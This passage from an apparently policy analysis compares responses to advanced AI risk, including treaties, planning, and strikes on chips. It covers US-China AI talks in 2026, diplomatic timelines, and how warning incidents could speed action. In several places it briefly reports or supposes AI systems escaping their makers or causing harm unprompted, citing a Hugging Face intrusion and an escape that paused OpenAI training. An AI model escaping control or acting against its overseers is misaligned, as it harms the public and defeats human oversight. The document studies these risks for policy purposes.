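| Response | When it has to begin | If the middle period lasts years | If there is no middle period |
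|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Before AI automates AI research | May give up years of useful progress unnecessarily | Already in force when the danger appears |
| Planning (CNAS) | Now, at little cost | Gives leaders tested options | Saves weeks, which may be too few |
| Rideout (Frelinger and Mueller) | Years ahead | Makes an attack less tempting | Limits some of the damage |
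| Resilient Equilibrium (Mazarr) | Years ahead | Fits this case best | Relies on promises that nobody has tested |

A government could combine most of these proposals, since planning, building resilience and negotiating don't require a decision to attack. The main conflict is that the other proposals accept continued AI progress and the treaty does not. Dispersing and hiding AI chips, which Mazarr recommends as protection against attack, would also make them much harder for treaty inspectors to count.

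### What leaders were doing in late 2026

The proposal in Washington closest to MIRI's is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

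The Congress elected in November 2026 meets in January 2027, with Democrats in control of both houses. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to be at the top of its agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely. But any bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Otherwise, supporters would have to wait for a different president, and Trump's term runs until January 2029.

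Britain wants an international agreement first. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Many governments could sign up to these principles, but nothing in the list would limit the size of a training run or provide for force against a country that exceeded a limit.

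The American-Chinese talks matter more, since those two countries have most of the advanced AI and could together stop a large part of it. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that he still saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

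The leaders met again in Washington on 25 September. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, and the White House said they preferred the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". They made no binding agreement. Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the two sides would keep talking and discuss how to notify each other of incidents. Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said that AI should stay under human control.

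At their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi went slightly further and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into its definition. A Euronews headline from the same day, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), appears to conflict with this agreement. Both accounts can be true if the guardrails are a loose understanding between two governments, which Trump would not regard as global regulation. The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, so the rivalry continued alongside the talks.

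### Whether diplomacy could keep up

The two governments held their first dialogue about four months after the leaders' instruction and agreed on guardrails two months later. That is fairly quick for diplomacy, but six months would use up half of a one-year window before either side had inspected a data centre.

The Cold War gives some idea of how fast frightened rivals can reach agreements. The Cuban missile crisis ended in late October 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline between their capitals the following June, and in August 1963 they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Talks on a test ban had dragged on since 1958, mainly because of a dispute over inspections. The three governments finished about nine months after the crisis, largely by leaving out underground tests, because a ban on those would have required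 inspectors on the ground.

An AI treaty could not take that shortcut. Training runs take place inside ordinary-looking buildings, and a limit that nobody could check would do little to reassure a worried government. If negotiators matched the nine months of 1963 and members then needed another year to find their chips and put them under monitoring, the process would take 21 months. If the window lasts two years, leaders could start the process up to three months after the first warning sign. If it lasts one year, they would have to start nine months before that sign.

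Governments could decide on military action later than on the treaty, because a president with a finished plan could order a strike within days. A company with a working off switch can stop its own AI in seconds. Both measures can wait for better evidence if somebody has prepared them. But a late strike on the chips would gain at most about three years, and only in the most extreme scenario. If leaders put off the treaty until they feel sure of the danger, force may be the only measure fast enough to use, and by then it may achieve little.

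### What a warning incident could change

Governments might move faster after a frightening incident that fell short of disaster. In the example, suppose such an incident at the early date convinced leaders that the danger was 30%, when action could still remove 80% of it. Acting then would be worth 24 points, twice as much as in the best row of the table. A similar incident at the late date would add almost nothing, since leaders would already be convinced.

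Mazarr expected such "threat moments" to begin within months of his essay. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July and the escape that led OpenAI to pause its training in September seem to fit his description of AI systems that cause harm unprompted. OpenAI changed its procedures within weeks. Governments have been slower and have so far produced mostly bills and talks.

Some evidence also suggests that a serious warning can pass almost unnoticed. In late September Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, described a dangerous episode between the two nuclear powers and complained that the technology world was too busy with imaginary catastrophes to pay attention to a real one. Even a near miss between the two most powerful countries may not be enough of a warning if the public never sees the damage or experts disagree about AI's role.

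Governments' response would also depend on the kind of incident. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States put more money into missiles, space and science. A sudden Chinese breakthrough in AI could likewise push Americans towards a faster race instead of a treaty. An AI that escaped from its makers and did visible harm in several countries would give governments a much better reason to cooperate, as long as they could agree that no state was behind it.

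Governments would also need prepared proposals to agree on. Smith and colleagues report that the officials in RAND's exercise on a rogue AI wanted a detailed response plan and the ability to analyze AI and cyberattacks quickly, both in place before the crisis. Scher and colleagues want a treaty text ready for the same reason. With these preparations, an early incident might cut months from the 21, mostly by shortening the negotiations. Finding and registering the chips would still take time, so governments would gain more by starting that work before an incident, when it commits them to very little. The notification mechanism that Washington and Beijing are discussing would also help, because each government could learn of an incident in the other's laboratories directly instead of waiting for its spies to discover it and guess the cause.
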